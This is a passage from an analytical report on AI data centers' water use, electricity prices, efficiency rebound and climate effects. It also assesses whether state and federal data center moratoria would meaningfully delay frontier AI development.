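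The figure of 720 billion gallons is much closer to plausible if it includes the water used to generate electricity. Cooling and power generation together used about 4.9 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, 300 TWh would take about 390 billion gallons, and the 580 TWh in the group's high forecast for all data centers would take about 750 billion. The figure is therefore a plausible upper estimate for the total water use of all US data centers, including power generation, but not for cooling the AI ones.

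Critics also get the numbers wrong. Macdonald's world total for data centers, for example, almost certainly covered a day rather than a year. The writer Andy Masley argued in *The AI water issue is fake* (2025) that data centers accounted for about 0.2% of US freshwater consumption in 2023, or only 0.04% counting just the water used on site. The on-site figure agrees with the federal estimates, but those estimates give nearly 0.5% when power generation is included, more than twice Masley's 0.2%. He is right that data centers use little of the country's water, and he would be right even if the share were several times higher.

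National shares of water use can't establish how large the environmental harm is, because the effect of a site depends on the local supply. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment running continuously, and using water at Google's average rate, would consume about 266 million gallons a year, or about as much as 6,800 households use indoors. That would barely affect a large city on a big river, but a dry county with 10,000 households might need a new source of water.

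Food & Water Watch reports that around two-thirds of the US data centers built since 2022 are in water-stressed regions. Being in such a region doesn't by itself show that a data center caused a shortage. In the Phoenix area, which the group cites, some homebuilders have paused construction because of drought, but cities and farms use far more of the region's water than data centers do.

The group also cites Newton County, Georgia, where residents reported dry taps after Meta built a data center nearby. Meta denies responsibility, and if the project did affect residents' wells, construction is a more likely cause than cooling. Mesa, Arizona, offers better evidence of unfair treatment. A 2019 deal there let Google pay $6.08 per 1,000 gallons for water while residents paid $10.80.

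Companies can save water with closed cooling loops, but the group points out that these can lose a quarter of their water each month and that air-based versions use more electricity. The monthly loss is a fraction of the water in the loop, so it is usually small compared with the loss from a system that evaporates water continuously. The extra electricity matters more, because if it comes from a coal or gas plant, the water used there offsets part of the saving at the data center.

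### Household electricity bills

The December letter stated that electricity rates had risen more than 21% since 2021, "driven largely by the rapid build-out of data centers". Rates did rise by that much, but consumer prices in general rose by roughly the same amount. Food & Water Watch's later report gives a 31% increase between 2020 and 2025. General inflation over that period was about 24%, so the increase after inflation was around 6%.

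The IEA compared changes in electricity prices and demand between 2019 and 2024 across US states, EU countries and three Asian markets, and found no clear relationship. US states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. The comparison does not adjust for fuel costs, taxes or subsidies, and it ends before the large increase in data center demand in 2025. It also uses statewide averages, which could hide price increases near clusters of data centers.

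New demand can raise or lower electricity bills because building plants and lines accounts for 40–60% of an electricity system's cost. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which works out to $100 per MWh. A data center then adds 1 TWh of demand. If the utility can meet that demand with its existing plants and lines, fixed costs fall to about $91 per MWh. They rise above $100 per MWh if new construction adds more than $100 million a year.

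| What happens | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| No data center | $100 |
| Existing plants and lines have room for it | $91 |
| The utility spends another $200 million a year to serve it | $109 |
| The utility spends that much, but the data center uses only half the electricity expected | $114 |

If the operator paid the $200 million itself, other customers would be better off. According to the IEA, regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed charges designed to shift such costs to data centers, but few states require data centers to cover them in full.

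The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the large grid region that includes Virginia. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available at times of peak demand, and customers cover the cost. The price rose from about $29 per MW per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion total.

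For a household that adds 2.5 kilowatts to peak demand, a price of $270 per megawatt-day comes to about $246 a year. If data centers caused the same share of this household's charge as they did of the total charge, they cost the household about $13 a month. The estimate isn't exact, because delays in connecting new power plants and changes to the auction rules also raised the price. If some of the expected data centers are never built, households will have paid for demand that did not exist.

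Data center growth doesn't have to raise power prices. Texas has one of the fastest-growing data center markets, but in March 2026 traders expected power prices there to stay fairly flat through 2030, partly because developers are adding so much solar, wind and battery capacity. The evidence strongly supports the claim that data centers have raised bills in PJM since 2025, but it doesn't support the claim that they caused most of the national rise in rates since 2021. Higher bills are a good reason to change who pays for the grid, but they are a different kind of harm from pollution, since a data center running on clean power could raise them just as much.

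### What companies don't disclose

All the global figures are modelled estimates, not meter readings. The IEA starts with industry data on server shipments, estimates how much power each type of server draws and how heavily it is used, and then adds cooling and other overhead. Many of the assumptions about servers come from American data and are applied to the whole world.

Small errors in these assumptions can change the estimates substantially. In the agency's data, the world's data centers had 114,000 MW of installed capacity in 2025 and used 48% of it on average. If the true average were 53%, they would have used about 50 TWh more, which is roughly 70% of that year's growth in consumption. The agency estimates that US data centers used 154 TWh in 2023, while Slocum gave Congress a figure of 176 TWh.

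Even the largest companies publish incomplete data. Amazon's cloud business doesn't publish its data centers' electricity use in a form the agency could use, so the agency derived it from figures on water. The estimate of 180 million tonnes of CO2 excludes emissions from backup generators, and operators rarely say how often they run these generators.

A company-wide total for water use doesn't show which river or aquifer supplied a site, or how much the site took on the hottest day of the year. A council needs both facts to judge the risk to its own supply, but developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before disclosing this information.

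The most important missing number for a cap on frontier AI is how much electricity goes to training. No company regularly publishes a breakdown between training, experiments, inference and other computing. In the illustration above, research computing used between 2% and 22% of data center electricity, depending on the size of the runs. A regulator could narrow that range considerably by requiring developers to report their chip-hours and energy use for each purpose, which they already need to know to manage their costs.

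## Whether efficiency and climate uses of AI will offset growth

Limits on AI's scale would be unnecessary if its environmental harm were going to shrink anyway. That could happen if AI became efficient enough for its electricity use to level off, as Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 for training. The harm would also matter less if AI cut emissions elsewhere by more than its data centers add.

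### Google's figures for a single prompt

The most detailed evidence of rising efficiency comes from a study Google published in August 2025. Elsworth and colleagues measured the power machines drew while serving text prompts in the Gemini assistant, including those running the smaller models that sort and route requests, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They put the median prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about what a television uses in nine seconds.

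| Where the energy goes | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle backup machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

The median prompt caused 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent emissions and consumed 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy and caused 44 times the emissions. Changes to the models cut energy use 23-fold, and keeping the machines busier cut it another 1.4-fold. Emissions fell more than energy use mostly because the electricity was cleaner, largely through Google's purchases.

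A 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt took about 8 Wh in May 2024. In 2023, Alex de Vries had estimated only about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request, so Google's starting point may have been unusually inefficient. In July 2026, Google was still citing the 2024–2025 comparison but warned that the figure could change with new models and user behavior.

Besides training, the study excludes external networks, users' devices, and image and video requests. Its emissions figure is market-based, and a location-based figure would be about 0.09 grams per prompt, three times as much. The water figure covers only cooling. Adding the water used to generate power, at the US average rate, would raise it to about 1.3 milliliters. Even with these corrections, a single text prompt does very little harm.

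Google's choice to report a median matters more for the total. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 2 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 40% to 60% and neither model becomes more efficient, the median falls 90%, from 2 Wh to 0.2 Wh, but the overall average falls only 28%, from 1.28 Wh to 0.92 Wh.

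Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very heavy prompts would distort the mean. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical request, but Gemini's total electricity use includes the heavy prompts too. The study gives neither the mean nor the number of prompts, so outsiders can't calculate that total.

### Smaller prompts, larger totals

Google's data centers used more than 42 TWh in 2025, 11.8 TWh more than the year before, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). The company's electricity demand was about 3.5 times its 2019 level, Axios reported. The extra 11.8 TWh would power about 135 billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, or 16 for every person on Earth, so ordinary text prompts can't explain the growth.

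The IEA makes a similar calculation for the whole industry. Ten billion requests a day, at 1 Wh each (a high estimate), would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of all data center electricity. Much of the capacity that companies plan to build must be for other uses, such as training, video or more demanding requests.

According to the agency's figures, one open model uses about 0.05 Wh of chip energy for a plain text answer, 7.6 Wh when it reasons step by step, and about 50 Wh when it also works as an agent on a task with several stages. If one in every 100 median Gemini prompts became a 50 Wh task, the average energy per request would roughly triple.

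Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that efficiency and clean energy purchases avoided 58 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, and that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. But Google probably would not have done the same amount of computing with much less efficient equipment, because the cost would have been enormous.

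### Why a fall in cost is not a fall in energy

The price of AI has also fallen very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they report that this cost fell 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023.

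In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, 750 times less. Other estimates vary considerably. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual price falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

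Electricity is only a small part of these costs. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years. If it draws 1.25 kilowatts, like Olmo 3's chips, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about $3,500 over the chip's life, roughly a tenth of the total. A company can therefore cut its prices by accepting a lower profit or paying less for chips, without saving any energy. Smaller models and better software save both money and electricity, so cost and energy use tend to fall together, but a much smaller fall in energy use could accompany a 13-fold fall in cost.

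A fixed test score is also a poor guide to what people use. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the most capable models has become more expensive, even though reaching any given level of performance has become cheaper.

### How rebound works

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The engines made coal power cheaper, and people found more uses for it. This is an extreme rebound effect, in which extra use more than cancels the saving. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency improves, and demand responds to the lower price.

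Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, ε. It is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of an AI task falls in proportion to the energy it takes, e, and the elasticity stays constant, then:

- number of tasks ∝ e^(−ε)
- total energy = e × number of tasks ∝ e^(1−ε)

Greater efficiency reduces total energy use if ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. The table shows the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain, which would cut energy use by 90% if AI use didn't change.

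| ε | Number of tasks | Total energy | Share of the 90% saving that rebound cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | One tenth | None |
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Half | 45% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | No change | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | Double | More than 200% |

The formula exaggerates the rebound from some improvements, because the price of a task can fall by less than its energy use. If a new chip costs the same and works at the same speed but draws a tenth of the electricity, and electricity was a tenth of the cost, each task becomes only about 9% cheaper. With an ε of 1.3, use would rise by about 13%, and total energy would still fall by almost 89%. The formula fits much better when a model needs a tenth of the chip time, because that cuts nearly all of the cost by a factor of ten. Most of Google's gain came from changes to its models.

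Rebound can also happen without a change in price. A company that can't get enough power for a site can install twice as many chips there if each draws half the electricity.

### How strongly demand responds

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that market pressure on AI companies strengthens rebound effects. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review that draws on their work, describes how companies reinvest efficiency savings in larger markets, more production and new demand. It also cites them on effects in industries far from the original improvement. Savings might therefore not last, and how much of a saving rebound cancels depends on the value of ε.

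Nobody seems to have measured the price elasticity of demand (ε) for AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulated a 50% price cut and found that use rose more than proportionally, which implies an ε above 1. But this result depends on how the simulation represents customers, and real customers may behave differently.

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the fall was tenfold and all that electricity went to comparable tasks, the number of tasks rose 15-fold. If efficiency caused the whole rise, the elasticity of AI use with respect to efficiency (ε) is roughly 1.2.

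That estimate is probably too high. Major AI companies also reported three times as many users, and some of those people would have come anyway because the models had improved. If the entire tripling had nothing to do with price, efficiency accounts for only a fivefold rise in tasks, and ε is 0.7. AI's electricity use would then be half what it would have been without the efficiency gains, but still 50% higher than before. An ε below 1 doesn't guarantee that the total will fall, because demand can grow for other reasons.

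Spending on computing has risen even as the price of a given result has fallen sharply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this spending is for training and for expected future customers, so it doesn't measure demand at today's prices. Still, the company has not responded to cheaper AI by buying less computing.

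Demand could eventually level off because people have only so much time to type questions and read answers. The IEA points out that AI agents weaken this limit, since they can keep working while nobody is waiting for a reply.

### Emissions that AI might cut elsewhere

AI could still help the climate if it reduced emissions in other industries. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, while electricity for data centers and AI would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

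| Sector | How AI would help | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better forecasting and grid management get up to 20% more from wind and solar capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better and cheaper alternative proteins raise their market share from 8–14% to between 18% and 50% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More people share vehicles or buy electric ones | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues rated low-carbon products on cost, appeal and ease of access, and judged how AI would improve those ratings by 2035. They then converted the ratings into market shares based on how similar technologies were adopted. The result depends heavily on judgments about AI, such as how much it will improve the taste of alternative proteins. The power estimate is optimistic, since a solar panel's output depends mostly on the weather and better forecasting mainly recovers electricity that the grid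 would otherwise waste.

The estimate of the harm is cautious, however, because even its lower end exceeds the roughly 0.35 billion tonnes the IEA now projects for data centers in 2035. If the IEA is right, AI would need to deliver only about 11% of the lowest estimate of savings to offset data centers' emissions.

The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case is a scenario in which industries make wide use of existing AI applications, such as heating and cooling controls that save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving that make vehicles 5–10% more efficient. In this scenario, AI cuts CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times the data center emissions in the agency's central projection. The reduction is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

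The agency sees no momentum toward such wide adoption and says the actual effect could be marginal. Energy companies told it that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for example if passengers switch from public transport to driverless cars.

The IEA's 2026 figures suggest that AI could either reduce or increase energy demand overall. Well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcome the obstacles. But economic growth driven by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%.

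### Whether the savings need frontier models

Heating controls and wind forecasts don't need highly capable models. The IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes of savings counts only existing applications, so a cap on more capable models would barely affect it. Stern and colleagues also consider AI in its current form, but the savings they estimate from food and electric cars partly depend on discovering new proteins and battery materials, which stronger models could plausibly help with.

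Google's record is similar. Brandt writes that nine products, including thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps and tools for planning solar farms, helped customers cut emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025. She says this is roughly three times Google's own emissions, but the company's definition of its footprint excludes part of its supply chain and credits its clean energy purchases. With local grid emissions and the reported supply chain counted, the figures that Ernst & Young reviewed put Alphabet's emissions at about 31 million tonnes, which makes the savings 1.3 times the company's emissions. One of the nine products is Waymo, a driverless taxi service, which is close to the IEA's example of how rebound could cancel savings.

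These savings offset the growth of frontier AI only if they depend on that growth. If industries can get most of them from small or existing models, a government could cap larger models and keep most of the savings. Frontier models may still produce something much more valuable, such as a cheap way to make cement without CO2. The IEA's scenario excludes such breakthroughs, and nobody can reliably estimate their effect.

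### AI in oil and gas

AI also helps companies extract fossil fuels, and the estimates of its climate benefits leave this out. Stern and colleagues state that they did not consider AI's effects on emission-intensive activities. The IEA counts one benefit in oil and gas, earlier detection of methane leaks, but doesn't subtract emissions from any extra production. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that digital technologies lower the cost of extraction, which can raise demand for oil and gas and slow their replacement.

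The size of this effect is unknown, but it wouldn't have to be large to matter. The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, and burning a barrel emits roughly 0.43 tonnes of CO2. If cheaper extraction raised consumption by 1%, emissions would rise by about 157 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as the 180 million tonnes from generating electricity for all the world's data centers. *Within Bounds* demands an end to AI contracts with the oil and gas industry, which addresses an effect that the estimates leave out.

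### Whether growth will contain itself

AI's electricity use would level off only if computing grew no faster than hardware efficiency. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen 30–40% a year, according to the IEA, and the gains are slowing. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Better software saves electricity only if companies respond by buying fewer chips or leaving some idle, because a busy chip draws much the same power however useful its work is.

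Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. Investors may lose patience, and shortages of memory chips and grid connections already restrict construction. But the IEA projects that data centers' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030 even with substantial further gains in efficiency, so efficiency is unlikely to contain the growth this decade. Emissions could level off sooner than electricity use if the power supply became clean quickly enough. So far, Brandt writes, Google's AI infrastructure is growing faster than the grid is decarbonizing, even though Google is one of the world's largest corporate buyers of clean energy.

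## Whether limiting data centers would slow frontier AI

If efficiency doesn't contain the growth of data centers, governments can still halt construction. Some supporters of a halt hope it would also slow frontier model development. Any slowdown would depend on how much new computing capacity the halt prevents and on what developers do with the capacity they already have.

### From buildings to models

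A developer needs a site with enough power, and chips to fill it, to produce a frontier model. Developers split the chips' time between research, training and serving users, and more research and training usually lead to a more capable model. A moratorium on new data centers restricts only the site, so operators can still put newer chips in old buildings, and developers can move chips from serving users to training.

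Epoch AI estimated how long a developer waits between planning an investment in computing and using it.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
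| An upgraded chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Construction times vary a good deal between sites. xAI built its first Memphis data center in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to take four or five years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites, based on Epoch AI's satellite images and permit records. Getting power from the grid can take longer than building the data center. According to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, the wait has grown from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more.

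### When a halt would begin to bind

Suppose a country stops approving sites in January 2027 but lets approved projects continue. If a site takes two years to build, the country will keep opening data centers at the usual rate until about January 2029. Brookings points out that moratoria won't slow projects already under construction.

In May 2026 the largest AI data center, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, had the computing power of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Hyperion, where work has already begun, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Even if governments approved no new sites, the computing power of the largest site would grow almost fivefold in 19 months.

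A halt on construction itself would constrain developers much sooner, because they open big campuses in phases. The federal bill covers expansions and upgrades as well as new sites, according to *Resolved*, a guide for competitive debaters. Without that provision, companies could add buildings to their existing campuses.

A short pause in permits might not delay some projects. If a developer has to wait four years for a grid connection and can apply for the permit in the meantime, a one-year pause in permits won't change the opening date.

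### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the world's AI computing grows by a factor g each year, and a one-year ban removes a share s of the new capacity. If the world starts with one unit of computing, it would have g units a year later without the ban, and 1 + (g − 1)(1 − s) with it. If growth then returns to its usual rate, the world stays behind by:

- delay in years = ln(g / (1 + (g − 1)(1 − s))) / ln g

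Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so the table uses g = 3.

| Share of new capacity removed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 hours |
| 1% | 2.2 days |
| 10% | 23 days |
| 50% | 4.4 months |
| 75% | 7.6 months |
| 100% | 1 year |

The exact growth rate has little effect on the length of the delay. At a more recent estimate of 2.6 times a year, removing half the new capacity causes a delay of 4.6 months. The result depends more on the assumptions that no blocked project moves elsewhere, that companies never make up the lost construction, and that AI progress tracks the amount of computing. The delay also starts only when the blocked sites would have opened, possibly years after the ban.

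Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban in a single state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley reports the figure without its derivation and adds that it assumes none of the blocked data centers are built elsewhere, which he thinks is unrealistic.

In the model above, 5 to 10 hours corresponds to 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's new capacity. The world had roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Another tripling would add 32 million in a year, and 0.1% of that is 32,000. At the power use of OpenAI's sites, 32,000 H100 equivalents would need about 36 MW, which is less than New York's threshold for a single data center.

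A ban in a typical state would probably have a larger effect. If the United States gets three-quarters of new capacity and spreads it evenly over 50 states, each state has 1.5%, and a one-year ban in one of them delays progress by 3.3 days in the model. Narayanan's figure may be too low for such a state, unless he assumed that progress depends less on computing than it does in the model. But a three-day delay would hardly matter to anyone who fears dangerous AI.

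### New York and Texas

Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* predicts that New York's order will have a limited immediate effect on national data center growth. Epoch AI lists one site in the state, Lake Mariner, whose users include Anthropic. It should grow from about 110,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026 to 470,000 in March 2027. Preventing that expansion would remove about 1.1% of a year's new capacity and delay capacity growth by about two and a half days. The order may not affect the expansion, because projects with complete applications can continue.

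Texas could matter much more. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and the grid operator delayed its review of the projects (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). The directive could delay about 300 large data centers (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026) but left out many others. In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

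The requests total 474 GW, about four times the capacity of all the world's data centers in 2025. Companies will never build most of it, so the number of stalled applications is a poor guide to how much computing the pause prevents. The large campuses are a better guide. Two neighboring projects in Abilene, for OpenAI and Microsoft, should together have about 2.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2027. If Texas were due to host 15% of the world's new capacity, a complete one-year halt there would delay the growth of global capacity by about five weeks.

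The economist Noah Smith argues in his Noahpinion post *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that bans in a few states wouldn't affect AI progress, because a data center in Texas can do the same work as one in New York. He thinks bans in almost every state could have serious economic consequences. The pause in Texas makes relocation harder, since Texas was an obvious destination.

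Some data center projects may stop for lack of money even without limits. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Banning a project that investors would have canceled anyway causes no delay, so the share s should count only the sites that companies would otherwise have finished.

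### Using existing computing differently

Data center operators can replace old chips without constructing new buildings. Because the best chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year, upgrades could increase computing capacity at existing sites without using more power. If upgrades raised capacity by 20%, a one-year worldwide halt on new data centers would delay frontier AI by about ten months instead of twelve.

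Frontier developers can also outbid other users for computing. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If the supply stayed fixed and those two started with 20% of it, they would need 80% to quadruple their computing in a year, which is roughly how fast OpenAI has been growing.

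They could get some of that computing but not all of it, since Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing. Anthropic, for example, has already agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. In a shortage, smaller developers and companies that use AI chips for other purposes would probably lose access to computing first.

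A developer can also move chips from serving users to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference. Shifting half of the inference computing to research would increase research computing by a third, or about three months of growth at the world rate. It would also sharply reduce what Anthropic could sell, and sales help pay for the next model. Some inference computing can't be moved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not control the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer the developers' models to cloud customers.

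Developers could also make final training runs larger by shifting computing from other research. These runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Raising their share to half could have made them five times larger with no new chips. Epoch AI expects that when total computing grows more slowly, such a shift could let training runs keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two. If total computing didn't grow at all, final runs that started at a tenth of it could grow at that rate for about 17 months before using all of it.

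A one-year halt could end before it had any visible effect on the size of the largest models. But researchers would run fewer of the experiments they need to find better training methods.

### Better algorithms and software

The delay formula leaves out improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If the computing available also triples each year, effective computing grows ninefold. Losing a year's growth in computing would then set progress back by ln 3 / ln 9, or half a year, so every delay in the table above would be half as long.

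How much limiting data centers would slow frontier AI depends partly on whether researchers can find improvements just as quickly with fewer chips. Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing to make new methods harder to discover, because developers would run fewer or smaller experiments. If so, completely halting that growth for one year would delay progress by between six and twelve months.

Developers can also improve the software around a finished model. An agent harness, which can be a few hundred lines of code, is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and gives it the results. Developers can also choose better instructions and background documents for the model to read. This work requires no new data center and far less computing than training, so some people argue that moratoria do not affect software progress.

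A model can solve more tasks if software checks its answers and lets it retry the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks on the first attempt, and a program can reliably recognize a correct answer. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75%, and a third to 87.5%. With up to three attempts allowed, the model averages 1.75 per task. Programmers can already check code with automated tests, and mathematicians can check proofs by computer. Real gains are often smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to fail at it repeatedly.

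These methods still use computing. Extra attempts and teams of agents multiply the work per task, so a shortage of data centers would make them more expensive. Developers can get more from each chip, but only up to a point. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of computing supported almost 80% more agent work. Newer chips may explain part of that gain, and a moratorium would limit the space for installing them. It would probably slow software progress too, but much less than it would slow training.

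### Whether bans spare the training campuses

Masley argues that restrictions on data centers mainly affect inference. He writes that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and that he knows of no ban that has blocked one. In his view, restrictions would make AI slower and more expensive for the public while developers kept training stronger models. He considers this a bad trade for safety, partly because people would have less direct experience of what the models can do.

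Masley seems to be right about the bans so far, but training campuses do face opposition. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the company's US sites, reports a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the sites is planned, and local opposition to another in Michigan. In New Mexico, Project Jupiter faces a challenge to its well permits. Masley mentions xAI's Memphis site as an exception to the pattern of building far from angry neighbors.

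Power thresholds also affect training more than his argument suggests. New York's 50 MW minimum exempts smaller data centers, such as those for hospitals, as Tech Brew notes, but a new gigawatt campus would be far above it. Developers might respond by spreading a training run over several sites, a practice that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) predicts will become more common as power becomes a constraint. Restrictions on ordinary data centers could then affect training as well.

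Blocking a data center doesn't necessarily slow the work it was meant for, because developers can use many of the same chips for training and inference. If Ohio blocks a training campus, the developer can train at a site in another state and give its users less computing. It can also respond to a blocked inference site by moving some users to a training campus, which would delay its next model. A developer that cares most about having the best model will probably protect training, which would produce the result Masley fears. One that is short of money may protect service to its paying customers instead.

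### A national halt and chip exports

The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to Singh and colleagues. If it gets the same share of new capacity, a one-year national halt on new data centers would delay frontier AI by up to 7.6 months. If companies built a third of the blocked capacity abroad, the delay would fall to 4.4 months. Reallocating computing capacity and improving algorithms would shorten it further.

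Few other countries could quickly host the computing expected in American data centers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's power generation capacity, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Singh and colleagues find that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. However, Gulf states are offering energy and capital. OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates should have 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, more than half as many as Hyperion.

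If the United States stopped building data centers, chip factories would keep running. Chips meant for American sites could go to foreign buyers instead, so the world would lose less computing and American developers would lose part of their lead. Export controls, which the federal bill also includes, would block many of those sales. Masley says the main way he could be wrong about the backlash against data centers is if it led to a national moratorium with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up.

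Controls on foreign chips would make China depend more on its own. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's second Memphis data center, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This comparison suggests that the controls could slow Chinese developers considerably, although one site can't show how much computing China has in total.

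If companies stored the unsold chips, they could install them as soon as the halt ended and make up much of the lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to doubt that they would catch up completely. More capable systems attract researchers and help produce useful data, which speeds further progress. A halt would delay those benefits, and stockpiled chips can't replace them. Chip makers would also have little reason to keep producing for years without buyers, so a long halt would probably reduce the supply of chips.

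### Why a local rule can work without slowing AI

New York's order has local aims, including protecting the grid and nearby communities and making data centers help pay for infrastructure, as Sataua (2026) reported in *‘New York will lead the way’*. None of these aims requires AI to develop more slowly. A rule that makes a data center pay for its own power lines succeeds if other customers' bills don't rise, even if the site opens on time and trains a frontier model.

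Suppose a dry town refuses an AI data center with 100 MW of computing equipment. The town saves the water the data center would have used, about 266 million gallons a year, even if it is built elsewhere. Under the delay formula, the refusal sets AI back about 15 hours if the data center is never built, and not at all if the developer builds it elsewhere on schedule.

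## Whether environmental and safety campaigners can act together

A town can save its water by refusing a data center, but probably only a national halt with export controls would slow frontier AI much. Neither environmental nor safety campaigners could get such a halt through Congress on their own. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have written a bill that offers something to both groups, and safety advocates disagree about whether to support it.

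### What the federal bill would do

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House on June 24. The Senate version begins with 16 findings, most of them quotations from technology executives and researchers. Six are predictions about jobs or automation. Another is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", and six more cite calls to regulate or pause AI, including the 2023 pause letter. Only one concerns resources, the land and electricity for Meta's campus in Louisiana, and none mentions water or emissions.

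The halt covers a site that meets either of two tests:

- It develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power use.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

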